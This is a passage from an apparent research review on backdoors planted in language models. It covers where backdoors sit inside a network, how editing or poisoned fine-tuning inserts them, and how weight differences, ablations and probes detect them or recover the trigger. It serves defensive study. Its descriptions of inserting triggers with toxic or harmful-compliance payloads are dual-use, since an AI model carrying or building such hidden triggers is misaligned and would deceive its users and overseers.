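*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, avoided some of these problems by searching attention and MLPs together. The researchers planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then trained an on–off mask over the models' internal units. The training rewarded masks that left clean answers unchanged, restored normal answers to triggered prompts and switched off as few units as possible. Each unit is a single output of a weight matrix, which the paper calls a neuron whether it belongs to attention or to an MLP.

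Switching off 0.42% of the units in a Llama-3.1 model with a fixed-refusal backdoor reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%. The model also went back to answering triggered prompts normally, and its score for word overlap with normal answers on those prompts rose from 2.9 to 52.7, close to the original model's 50.1. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changed, at 72.0% compared with 72.5%.

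Masking whole heads also worked. Switching off 3.61% of them cut the ASR to 6.6%, a much better result than the earlier study got by removing a similar share of heads from Llama-2. The two studies used different models, but they also chose heads differently. The earlier study scored each head alone and removed the top ones, whereas masking selected them as a group and could account for heads that substitute for each other. The weak results in the earlier table therefore may not mean that those backdoors hardly used attention.

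A trained mask doesn't necessarily reveal the path the backdoor normally takes, because it is trained to find any small set of units whose removal restores normal answers. Yu, Fu and colleagues therefore also looked for a small part of the network that could produce the payload by itself. In Llama-3.1 they found one with about 1.7% of the units, which refused every triggered prompt and almost no clean ones.

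They conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, partly because this small part overlaps little with the part that gives normal answers. But they measure the overlap as a share of the whole model. It is about 1.7% of all units, which is nearly the entire backdoor part. In Qwen3, the backdoor part and the overlap are each about 6.8% of the units. So nearly all the units that were enough to produce the refusal also belong to the part that gives normal answers. This looks more like reuse than separation, although a shared unit may not do the same job in both cases.

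### Language heads in Gaperon

Lasnier and colleagues tested reuse more directly by comparing the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that have a related function in ordinary text. They used the Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

They first looked for where the model forms its representation of the trigger. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones of the same token length from Latin words. They then copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, layer by layer. The representation formed at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5 to 25% of the model's layers, which in the largest model meant the first four to seven. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, whose representation formed at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

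They used the same kind of patching to rank attention heads in two situations. "Trigger heads" were the ten that most raised the probability of a French or German continuation when their outputs were patched in from runs with the real trigger. "Language heads" were the ten that most raised it when their outputs were patched in from text already in that language, without the trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

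J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For each trigger and its own language, J was between 0.18 and 0.43. Each set had ten heads, so the two sets shared three to six. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. The expected J for two random sets is below 0.01, so chance can't explain the overlap.

The comparison also included Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers. Many of the same heads ranked highest for these languages too, so they seem to be general language heads rather than a by-product of the backdoors. In each model, the head with the strongest overlap also tended to produce similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

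Still, four to seven of the ten trigger heads in each comparison were not among the top ten language heads. The method also makes some overlap likely, because both rankings place heads higher if they raise the probability of French or German text. Any backdoor that makes a model write French has to change the output, and the heads that normally produce French are an obvious route. The overlap is therefore evidence about how the backdoor redirects the output, which is its last step, but much weaker evidence about how the model detects the trigger or carries the signal through the middle layers.

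Lasnier and colleagues measured how much worse the model predicted the foreign-language text after they removed the shared heads than after they removed the same number of random heads. For German, predictions were clearly worse in all three models, both with the trigger and with ordinary German text. For French, the difference was noticeable only in the smallest model and almost zero in the two larger ones.

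Their explanation is that the Gaperon models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it when these heads are missing. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for reuse in French shows only what the shared heads can do, not whether the backdoor needs them. For German, both kinds of evidence support reuse.

### A signal that doesn't look like French

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, in more detail than Lasnier and colleagues had. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 bring the trigger's tokens together at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%.

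These heads seem to assemble each word first and then add the words together. The success rate was at least 96% for every order of the three words except the complete reverse, where it was 70%. But shuffling the tokens across word boundaries left the individual heads with almost no effect. General machinery for reading words would behave roughly this way, although the model must also have learned something specific to these three words.

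The signal then stays at the last position through the remaining layers. Corrupting that position at any layer stopped the switch to French, but it also harmed the model's other abilities. A probe trained on ordinary text classified the triggered position as English through much of the middle and later layers, although it correctly classified ordinary French in every layer. Its classification of the triggered position changed to French only in the last layer. The last MLP accounted for about 62% of the effect and seems to turn the signal into French words.

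So this backdoor carries its own signal through most of the network and joins the route for ordinary French near the end, rather than just putting the model into the state that French text would produce. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that normally separates French from English. They add that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is most hidden, so the geometric description is less certain than the finding that probes miss the signal.

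The two Gaperon studies' findings differ more on the later heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found only an uncertain positive contribution between layer 8 and the last layer, from attention in layer 17. They replaced the trigger with random noise instead of similar Latin words, and they compared groups of French and English tokens instead of predicting one particular continuation. Either difference could affect which components appear important.

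Both studies also examine backdoors from pretraining, where the language machinery and the triggers could develop to fit each other. A backdoor added to a finished model has to use the existing machinery or change it. It might reuse more of that machinery or take a different kind of path to the output, and the Gaperon results don't show which.

The payload also matters, because these models can already write French and German. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing behaviour in the same way or need components of their own. The fine-tuned backdoors in the other studies don't settle this, because the models could already largely produce those payloads too, such as refusing a request or naming a news category.

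## Where in the network each backdoor sits

Calling a backdoor "local" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. Inserting it may have changed only a few weights. Its payload may depend on only a few components, so that switching them off stops it. Or only one place in the network may be able to hold it.

Each claim about a backdoor's location needs a different test. Comparing the weights before and after the edit or fine-tuning shows how far the change extends. Identifying the components the payload depends on requires ablating them, or restoring the original weights in one part of the model at a time. Testing whether the backdoor can sit only at that site requires trying to put it elsewhere. A backdoor can be local in one sense and not in the others. For example, a change to a single matrix may depend on attention heads in many layers to carry its signal.

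### Moving an edit to other layers

An edited backdoor is a small change by design. BadEdit alters one matrix in each of three of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Li and colleagues edited only two layers in Llama-2 and Falcon models.

Restoring those matrices to their original values will remove the backdoor, since nothing else has changed. Restoring just one might not be enough, because BadEdit spreads the edit across the layers. Li and colleagues report no test of undoing only part of an edit. The payload also depends on unedited layers before and after these matrices.

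Li and colleagues tested whether the backdoor had to sit in particular layers by moving the edit from its default position, layers 15 to 17, to other depths in GPT-2 XL. The attack success rate was close to 100% at any depth from layer 15 to layer 35, and notably lower in the first ten and last five layers. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger hardly changed at any depth. The backdoor was therefore not tied to one site, since more than two-fifths of the network could hold it.

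Edits near the end of the network probably work poorly because few attention heads remain in later layers to move the payload vector to the last position.

The first ten layers are harder to explain. In the Gaperon models, Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5 and 25% of the way through the network, which would be around layers 4 to 12 in GPT-2 XL. An edit in an earlier layer might have to use a key computed before that representation is complete. But BadEdit's default trigger is one short nonsense word, so its representation should take less processing to form than those of the three-word Gaperon triggers.

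Early layers can hold a backdoor learned through gradient descent. One BadEdit baseline trained only the first few layers of GPT-2 XL, but could change every matrix in them. (Li and colleagues describe this as five layers, although the number of weights they give fits three.) With the full set of reviews, its ASR reached 99.76%. With 15 reviews, the number BadEdit used, its ASR was 91% on plain prompts but zero when the prompt included worked examples. The low ASR of early edits therefore seems to result from restricting the edit to one type of matrix and a few examples, rather than from a limit on what early layers can hold.

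### Finding a fact and choosing a layer to edit

Li and colleagues chose their layers from the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a fact so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The experimenter then copies the clean activations of a few neighbouring layers back in and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Meng and colleagues averaged these measurements over many facts when they chose where ROME and MEMIT should edit.

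In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact helps choose the layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to overwrite each one at several depths. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits worked anyway. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most others.

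The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, which has no attention above it, because ROME averaged more than 96% of the maximum possible success at every other layer tested.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with MEMIT, with fine-tuning of one or five layers, and with edits that erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. At best, the tracing results explained about three more percentage points of the variation. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They add that this would be surprising, because a transformer's layers are not interchangeable and later layers depend on getting the right information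 from earlier ones.

These findings weaken the argument for BadEdit's default layers, which was already indirect because a new trigger has no stored fact to trace. They don't weaken the layer sweep, which is better evidence that those layers work because it measures the backdoor's success directly.

Gradient descent can put new information in even more places. Yang and colleagues trained 160 locations in Llama-3 8B, one at a time, and found that training nearly any single module could insert facts. In each of the 32 layers, they trained the whole layer, all of its attention, its whole MLP, and two of the MLP's matrices separately. Training attention alone also worked, although BadEdit never changes it.

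The locations differed more in their side effects. Success on reworded questions was highest after training in the early layers, around layers 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The location that best balanced this success with preserving the model's other abilities varied between models. It was the second MLP matrix of layer 22 in Llama-3 8B, the same matrix in layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral 7B.

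So a location can be a good choice even if others would also work. In slides for a talk on this work, Yang and colleagues say that the results challenge the hypothesis that models store knowledge locally. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment tested where training can add facts, and the pretrained model may still store its existing facts in fewer places. The experiment also used facts that the model should always give, whereas a backdoor has to stay inactive without its trigger, so a location that works for facts might not work for a backdoor.

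### What success at one site can show

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) report a stricter test. They studied truthfulness rather than a backdoor, in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads play a special role in truthfulness.

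Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with the best intervention they could find. They trained rank-one changes to raise the probability of true answers over false ones, and restricted the changes to particular heads. Training them at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training them across all the heads, but 16 random heads often worked equally well. They also tried 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough alone, though none of the five had scored well with the probes.

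The original difference between chosen and random heads was largely due to a weak intervention method. The same problem could affect any layer comparison that uses a single editing method, including BadEdit's sweep. However, truthfulness may be unusually easy to control from many places, because a constant push towards true answers can be quite effective. A backdoor also needs information about the trigger, which may not be available at a random head.

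A successful edit shows that the earlier layers make the trigger recognisable at the edited site and that the later layers can turn some vector added there into the payload. It doesn't show that the pretrained model kept related information there, or that poisoned fine-tuning would change the site. A failed edit is also weak evidence about the site, since a better method might have succeeded.

### Ablating a fine-tuned backdoor in GPT-2 Medium

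In ordinary fine-tuning, gradient descent determines where the backdoor forms, so researchers have to look for it afterwards. Lamparth and Reuel did this in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. In 3% of the training samples, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase into an ordinary passage from a book and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one.

Their attack success rate of 0.29 (0.03 without the trigger) is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's text, not a share of outputs.

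They ablated one module at a time, using its average output on text without the trigger. The table shows the ASR that remained:

| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

We can learn little about the backdoor from the first row, because these ablations also stopped the model from producing coherent language. In layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, ablating the MLP lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating the attention had only a small effect. Ablating the MLP in layer 5 made no difference, and ablating modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect.

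These results support Lamparth and Reuel's view that early MLPs matter most, but the backdoor doesn't depend completely on any one of them. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together reduced the ASR to 0.12, barely lower than ablating layer 3's alone. Perhaps both MLPs belong to the same path, so also ablating layer 2's has little further effect, and other components account for the remaining attack success.

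The ablation may also have made the model less toxic in general. Removing both MLPs lowered the score on untriggered text from 0.03 to 0.01, a proportional drop similar to the one on triggered text. However, these small scores are rounded too coarsely to confirm a general effect.

Ablating one module at a time can also miss the contribution of layers that substitute for each other, as attention heads can. The results for layers 9 to 24 therefore show that no single module there is essential, but those layers may still contribute.

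### Freezing modules during poisoning

Freezing a module's weights during fine-tuning tests whether training can build the backdoor without changing that module. Lamparth and Reuel repeated the poisoning of GPT-2 Medium with different MLPs frozen:

| Frozen during poisoning | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| MLP in layer 2 | 0.14 |
| MLP in layer 13 | 0.14 |
| MLP in layer 16 | 0.12 |
| MLP in layer 22 | 0.12 |
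| MLPs in layers 2 and 3, and the embeddings | 0.10 |

Freezing the MLP in layer 22 during training reduced the ASR as much as freezing the one in layer 2, even though ablating late MLPs after training had no significant effect. This suggests that the early MLPs are not the only place a backdoor can form. Lamparth and Reuel explain that freezing changes how training can proceed, so it may lead to a different backdoor in a different place.

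It is still odd that freezing one of 24 MLPs halved the ASR, since training could use all the others. The backdoor may still have been forming when training stopped, and freezing any module may have slowed it down. In much smaller, three-layer test models, Lamparth and Reuel found that training without changes to the MLPs took 50% longer and produced a much weaker backdoor. Random variation between training runs may also have contributed, but the GPT-2 Medium results include no estimate of it.

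Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, got a very different result with the same model, GPT-2 Medium. The trigger was a short phrase at the start of the prompt, which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The backdoor still had an ASR of 0.99 with the first six layers frozen. Those layers include all the MLPs that stood out in the ablation table above.

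This shows that fine-tuned backdoors in GPT-2 Medium don't have to sit in the early layers. When training can't change those layers, the layers above can learn the backdoor at almost full strength. This doesn't refute the ablation results, because the payloads and training differed. Khilar's models also kept their embeddings frozen throughout, so the backdoor didn't need the changes to the trigger's embedding that Lamparth and Reuel consider important.

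### Rebuilding a learned backdoor by hand

If researchers understood a learned backdoor well enough, they should be able to write it into a clean model without training. Lamparth and Reuel tried this, and their attempt is the closest existing work comes to recreating a fine-tuned backdoor by hand.

They replaced a whole MLP with a simple matrix. To build it, they recorded the MLP's outputs on a set of test inputs and found the few directions along which those outputs varied most. With two such directions, a₁ and a₂, the replacement turns an incoming vector h into

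σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂

The dot products measure how much of each direction is present in h. The scaling factors σ₁ and σ₂, the only numbers left to tune, set how strongly the replacement amplifies or reverses that direction.

In the small test models, replacing an MLP with a matrix of rank one or two restored the backdoor to its original strength. The score for negative words after the trigger was 0.35 both before and after the replacement. Lamparth and Reuel tuned the scaling factors to reproduce the original scores, so the match is limited evidence on its own. More convincingly, they could then turn the backdoor up or down. Lowering the scaling factor to 60% of its fitted value removed the negative words after the trigger, but negative text still led to negative words.

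The method worked less well in the backdoored GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 had reduced the ASR from 0.29 to 0.12, and inserting two-direction replacements raised it to 0.19, recovering about 40% of the loss. With other scaling factors, the replacements lowered the ASR to 0.07, so they could weaken the payload as well as strengthen it.

Lamparth and Reuel then used the same approach on a clean copy of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the two MLPs gave an ASR of 0.03, compared with 0.01 on text without the trigger. They also overwrote a random 40% of the numbers in the trigger tokens' embeddings with those from the embedding of a common swear word. Together, the two changes raised the ASR to 0.06.

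This shows at most that a hand-made change can push the model slightly in the intended direction. The model being imitated had only a weak backdoor, and the replacements restored less than half of what the ablation had removed. Some of the effect might also come from the embedding change alone, since it makes the trigger resemble a swear word, which might encourage toxic text even in an otherwise unmodified model. Lamparth and Reuel report no test of this.

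The form of the replacement also limited it. Each term writes along the same direction it reads, whereas a ROME edit can read the trigger's direction and write along any other. The replacement lacks the MLP's nonlinearity, so it can't ignore a weak signal while responding to a strong one. It also discards everything else the MLP did, which made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

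The failure to rebuild a strong backdoor therefore doesn't show that a learned one is too complicated to write by hand. A simpler test would be to copy the fine-tuned MLPs from layers 2 and 3 into the clean model. They would be compatible with its other layers because both models started from the same weights. If the trigger then worked, those two MLPs would hold most of what training had added. If it didn't, researchers could copy more parts until it did. They could then try to reproduce the effect of the smallest working set with an editing method.

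### Redundant changes in the early layers

Khilar did the reverse, restoring the original weights in parts of a backdoored model. This locates what training added more cleanly than ablation does. The main experiments used SmolLM2, which has 32 layers and 360 million parameters, and the backdoor had an attack success rate of about 1.00.

Restoring any block of four neighbouring layers left the backdoor working, but restoring roughly the first eight layers together removed it. Khilar had to restore 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. In the third model, the backdoor still worked after the first eight layers were restored.

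Khilar interprets this as a backdoor with several overlapping copies of its mechanism in the early layers. The results for the four-layer blocks fit that interpretation. The loss of the payload when more layers were restored is harder to interpret, because the later layers had been trained with the changed early layers. Restoring the original early layers could therefore disrupt the backdoor even if part of it were in the later layers.

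Khilar's other method, which identifies trigger tokens from the fine-tuned weights, uses the input-side matrices of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Restoring all of these matrices to their original values still left an ASR of 0.97. So changes to matrices can clearly reveal the trigger even when the backdoor doesn't need those changes.

Backdoors could also form outside the early layers in SmolLM2. With the first six layers frozen during poisoning, the ASR was still 1.00, and backdoors could form even with the first 13 frozen. But a backdoor in the later layers still depends on the early layers' output. When Khilar added the weight changes from an unrelated clean fine-tune to the 13 frozen layers, four of eight backdoors stopped working. Random changes of the same size broke none of them.

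In 17 backdoored SmolLM2 models, Khilar changed the weights of the first four layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of one token, usually part of the trigger. The average ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.14, although restoring any four layers to their original weights had not stopped the backdoor. These results are compatible because a restored layer still processes the trigger as it learned to in pretraining, and a later layer can respond to the result. Removing the trigger's direction also removes this processing. The payload can therefore depend on the early layers to process the trigger without depending on what fine-tuning changed in any four layers.

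Edited backdoors look more local than these fine-tuned ones mainly because the editor changed fewer places. BadEdit changes only three matrices, so restoring them removes the backdoor. The same would be true if gradient descent had trained a backdoor into only three matrices. Khilar's training could change every layer, so the backdoor could spread over several of them. No comparison of layers so far separates the effect of the method from the effect of how much of the network it could change.

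## What each kind of backdoor leaves in the weights

Anyone who has both the changed model and its base model can subtract their weights to find everything that the edit or fine-tuning changed. After a ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix. After full fine-tuning, almost every weight differs, and much of the difference may come from the ordinary training task rather than the backdoor.

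### What a change reads and what it writes

The standard way to take a weight difference apart is singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors all have length one. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. When the matrix receives an input m, the change adds

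ΔWm = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

to its output. The right singular vectors (the v's) therefore show what the change reads, the left ones (the u's) show what it writes, and the singular values show how strongly it does so.

A ROME edit has one such pair. Its reading direction is proportional to C⁻¹k\*, and its writing direction is proportional to r, the payload vector. Multiplying the reading direction by C removes the C⁻¹ factor, so someone with the weight difference and an estimate of C could recover the direction of the trigger's key, k\*. A BadEdit change has up to 30 pairs in each of its three matrices.

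Gradient descent can also produce a single pair. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proves this for a matrix that receives the same input k at every training step. Each step adds a column times kᵀ, so the total change has rank one however many steps there are, though its row is kᵀ rather than (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. In real poisoned fine-tuning, each matrix receives many different inputs, so the weight difference has many pairs, and it matters whether a few of them belong to the backdoor.

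### Tracing an edited fact

The first attempts to detect edits examined a model's activations and outputs instead of its weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods and compared how the models processed edited and unedited facts. The final layer's activations for the two groups were linearly separable after ROME edits and, to a lesser extent, after MEMIT edits. The paper attributes this to the models' high confidence in edited facts. The groups were not separable after edits with MEND or MALMEN, which train a separate network to predict the weight change. Detecting edits this way requires a list of facts to check, which is a problem for finding backdoors because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

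*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* looks for the edited layer without such a list or the original weights, using the fact that every row of a rank-one change is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction, so the edited matrix's rows became more alike. For one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows increased by more than 175 times its original value. This made the edited layer easy to pick out. In Llama 3 8B, about half the rows moved in each direction and the similarity did not increase significantly, so the test doesn't work for every rank-one edit.

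The edited matrix also contains information about which relation was edited, such as a person's occupation or native language. A simple classifier trained on matrices with known edits identified the correct relation out of two 92 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. With 30 relations, its accuracy was 65% in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

The researchers could even recover the new answer. They trained the other weights in the edited layer on 600 edited matrices to make the model output each edit's new answer when given a fixed, meaningless input. On new ROME edits, this worked 91 to 99% of the time in four models, and at least 87% of the time for relations that had not appeared in training. The equivalent for a backdoor would be to read the payload from the weights without knowing the trigger. But the edited answers were short names and nouns, and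 most payloads are more complicated.

### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Reversing an edit is trivial for anyone who has the original matrix. To reverse edits without it, the researchers applied singular value decomposition to the edited matrix and removed its strongest components, expecting the edit to be among them. The table shows, for 310 ROME edits, how often the model then gave its original answer and how often it still gave the edited one.

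| Model | Original answer, 1 component removed | Edited answer, 1 removed | Original answer, 15 removed | Edited answer, 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 7% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 61% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 95% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% | 63% | 25% |

In GPT-2 XL, the edit is essentially the strongest component of the matrix. In the newer models, it is spread over several of the strongest components, which also contain some of what the matrix learned in pretraining. Removing them could therefore harm the model, but Llama 3 performed as well on six general language tasks after the reversal as before.

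Other editing methods leave less obvious traces. MEMIT spreads each edit over several matrices, and removing components from all of them restored the original answer at most 55% of the time in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. Reversing its edits in GPT-2 XL required removing 475 of at most 1,600 components, and this restored the original answer only 81% of the time. The method for recovering the new answer had an accuracy below 3% on AlphaEdit.

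So a direct edit does not always stand out within the edited matrix. BadEdit uses MEMIT's type of update, so its backdoors would probably be harder to reverse in this way than ROME edits. This is only an inference, because these experiments all tested edited facts, not backdoors.

### Directions that flag triggered prompts

For fine-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan start from the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. In each layer they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, and keep the 20 strongest writing directions of each. They then run tens of thousands of ordinary chats through the model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. The method needs no examples of the trigger, and it flags a new prompt if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside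 the range recorded for that direction.

Some false positives are unavoidable. If a new chat is no different in kind from the n − 1 chats before it, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as the method processes more ordinary text.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The method flagged 97 to 100% of triggered prompts in four of five LoRA models. It flagged an average of 93 to 100% in fully fine-tuned models, depending on the type of trigger, and 99.7% in five models trained with reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. It wrongly flagged 0.2 to 0.7% of ordinary chats.

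In the fifth LoRA model, the method flagged only 27% of triggered prompts, or 67% when it also used the model's replies. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because some of the trigger words were common in the ordinary chats. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the figures rose to 53% and 70%, so common words may be only part of the reason.

The backdoor's direction is not always the strongest one. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, a single writing direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. But training had changed the same matrix more strongly in eleven other directions, whereas a ROME edit changes its matrix through a single pair of directions.

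The directions can also respond to the trigger before the backdoor works properly. Zhong and Raghunathan saved copies of their fully fine-tuned models every 100 training steps. The backdoors matured at around step 250, but for two of the three trigger types, the method already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The directions may belong to an early stage of the backdoor, or the model may only have learned to process the trigger differently. A control model trained on the trigger without a payload would help distinguish these explanations.

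### Decoding the writing directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues had such controls for their backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They took the four strongest writing directions from each of the same two matrices per layer and translated them into tokens with the logit lens and the newer J++-lens. The J++-lens first multiplies each direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. They estimated this matrix from the base model, so it contains no information about the backdoor.

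Combining the results from layers 8 to 31 gave one ranking of 72,558 tokens for each model. With the J++-lens, a word related to the payload ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The 12 settings are not independent, because they consist of six backdoored models and a variant of each. The table shows the best rank of any payload word in the six main models and their controls.

| Trigger and payload | Backdoored model, logit lens | Backdoored model, J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
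|---|---|---|---|
| A string; one hostile sentence, repeated | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| A string; remarks about whales | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| A rare word; compliance with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| Classical music; remarks about whales | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk; negative views of him | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |

In four of the six models, the writing directions pointed to the payload only if the model had the backdoor. The reading directions were less informative in these models because the trigger often ranked just as high in the controls. In the other two models, the payload is compliance with harmful requests. No specific word marks compliance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The controls had also been trained to refuse, and in the LoRA case the method detects only that training changed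 how the model refuses.

A payload word at the top of the list doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor either. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same list. The method also doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on a trigger.

These rankings also indicate how close fine-tuning comes to writing a single pair. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only one writing direction per layer, the best payload word ranked between 1st and 18th in five of the models and 63rd in the Musk model. This suggests that the strongest change in a layer often points towards the payload. However, the ranking combines 24 layers, whereas a ROME edit has one pair in the whole model. The high share of triggered examples in the training data probably also contributed to the high rankings.

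### Recovering the trigger

Khilar tried to find the trigger using only the reading side of the weight difference. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar estimated its typical input x to a matrix by running the base model, and then measured the length of ΔWx. In terms of singular vectors,

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

so a token scores highly if its input matches the directions that the changed matrix reads most strongly. Unlike Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for the trigger, which kept the four strongest directions, this score uses all of them.

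The raw score mostly reflects the base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a set of clean fine-tunes:

z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The method outputs the token with the highest z across the scanned matrices, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. In a comparison on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

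Khilar fixed the whole method before creating four of the test triggers, and everything except the choice of layers before creating the rest. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2 Medium, the top token was part of the trigger. The method also worked in all six backdoored versions of a small Qwen model, but Khilar reports those results separately because the model had learned the underlying task poorly.

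The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but always came with normal answers. The method therefore can't succeed by finding any unusual phrase. But the trigger's words also appeared in several decoys, so the model saw them more often than the words that appeared only in decoys, which may have helped the trigger rank first.

A control experiment with one trigger suggests that seeing the trigger phrases in training accounts for much of the trace, and that the payload strengthens it. Khilar ranked tokens by the raw score, using the base model as the reference. One trigger token ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers, and 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models.

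It is unclear whether the method would work in larger models, because Khilar's models had at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights. Its score for telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

### A trace that the backdoor doesn't need

As the previous section described, the backdoor still had an ASR of 0.97 after Khilar restored every scanned matrix. Khilar concludes that the method detects a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism.

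The changes might be a by-product of training on the trigger. They might also be one of the overlapping copies of the mechanism that Khilar's layer tests suggest. In that case, they would contribute to the backdoor even though it still works without them. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. The trace can therefore remain after the behaviour is gone, though it might once have been part of the mechanism.

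The trigger token does matter. Making the early layers ignore the recovered token's direction lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 0.14, while ignoring a random token's direction lowered it only to 0.65. The method therefore tends to find the right input, even though the backdoor doesn't need the weight changes used to identify that input.

The weight difference left by an edited backdoor contains only the changes that the editing formula computed to produce the payload and, in BadEdit, to protect the clean task. It is therefore everything the edit contributed to the mechanism, although the backdoor still needs the pretrained layers around it. A fine-tuned model's full weight difference must also contain everything that training contributed to the backdoor, since subtracting it restores the base model. But it includes changes for the ordinary task and any changes that the backdoor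 doesn't need, and a large singular value or a high token rank doesn't distinguish these from the changes that the backdoor does need.

Khilar restored only matrices that read from the residual stream, so the test does not show whether the directions that write to it are also by-products. Restoring the matrices that Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded, or removing only the strongest directions in them, would show whether the payload depends on those directions.

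## What survives further training and attempts at removal

People often fine-tune models they have downloaded, and a defender may do so to remove a backdoor. Further fine-tuning is also a rough test of whether edited and fine-tuned backdoors work in the same way, because if they do, the same training should weaken both by about the same amount. Similar results are weaker evidence than different ones, though, because training that is not specific to either mechanism can remove two backdoors that have little in common.

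### BadEdit after clean fine-tuning

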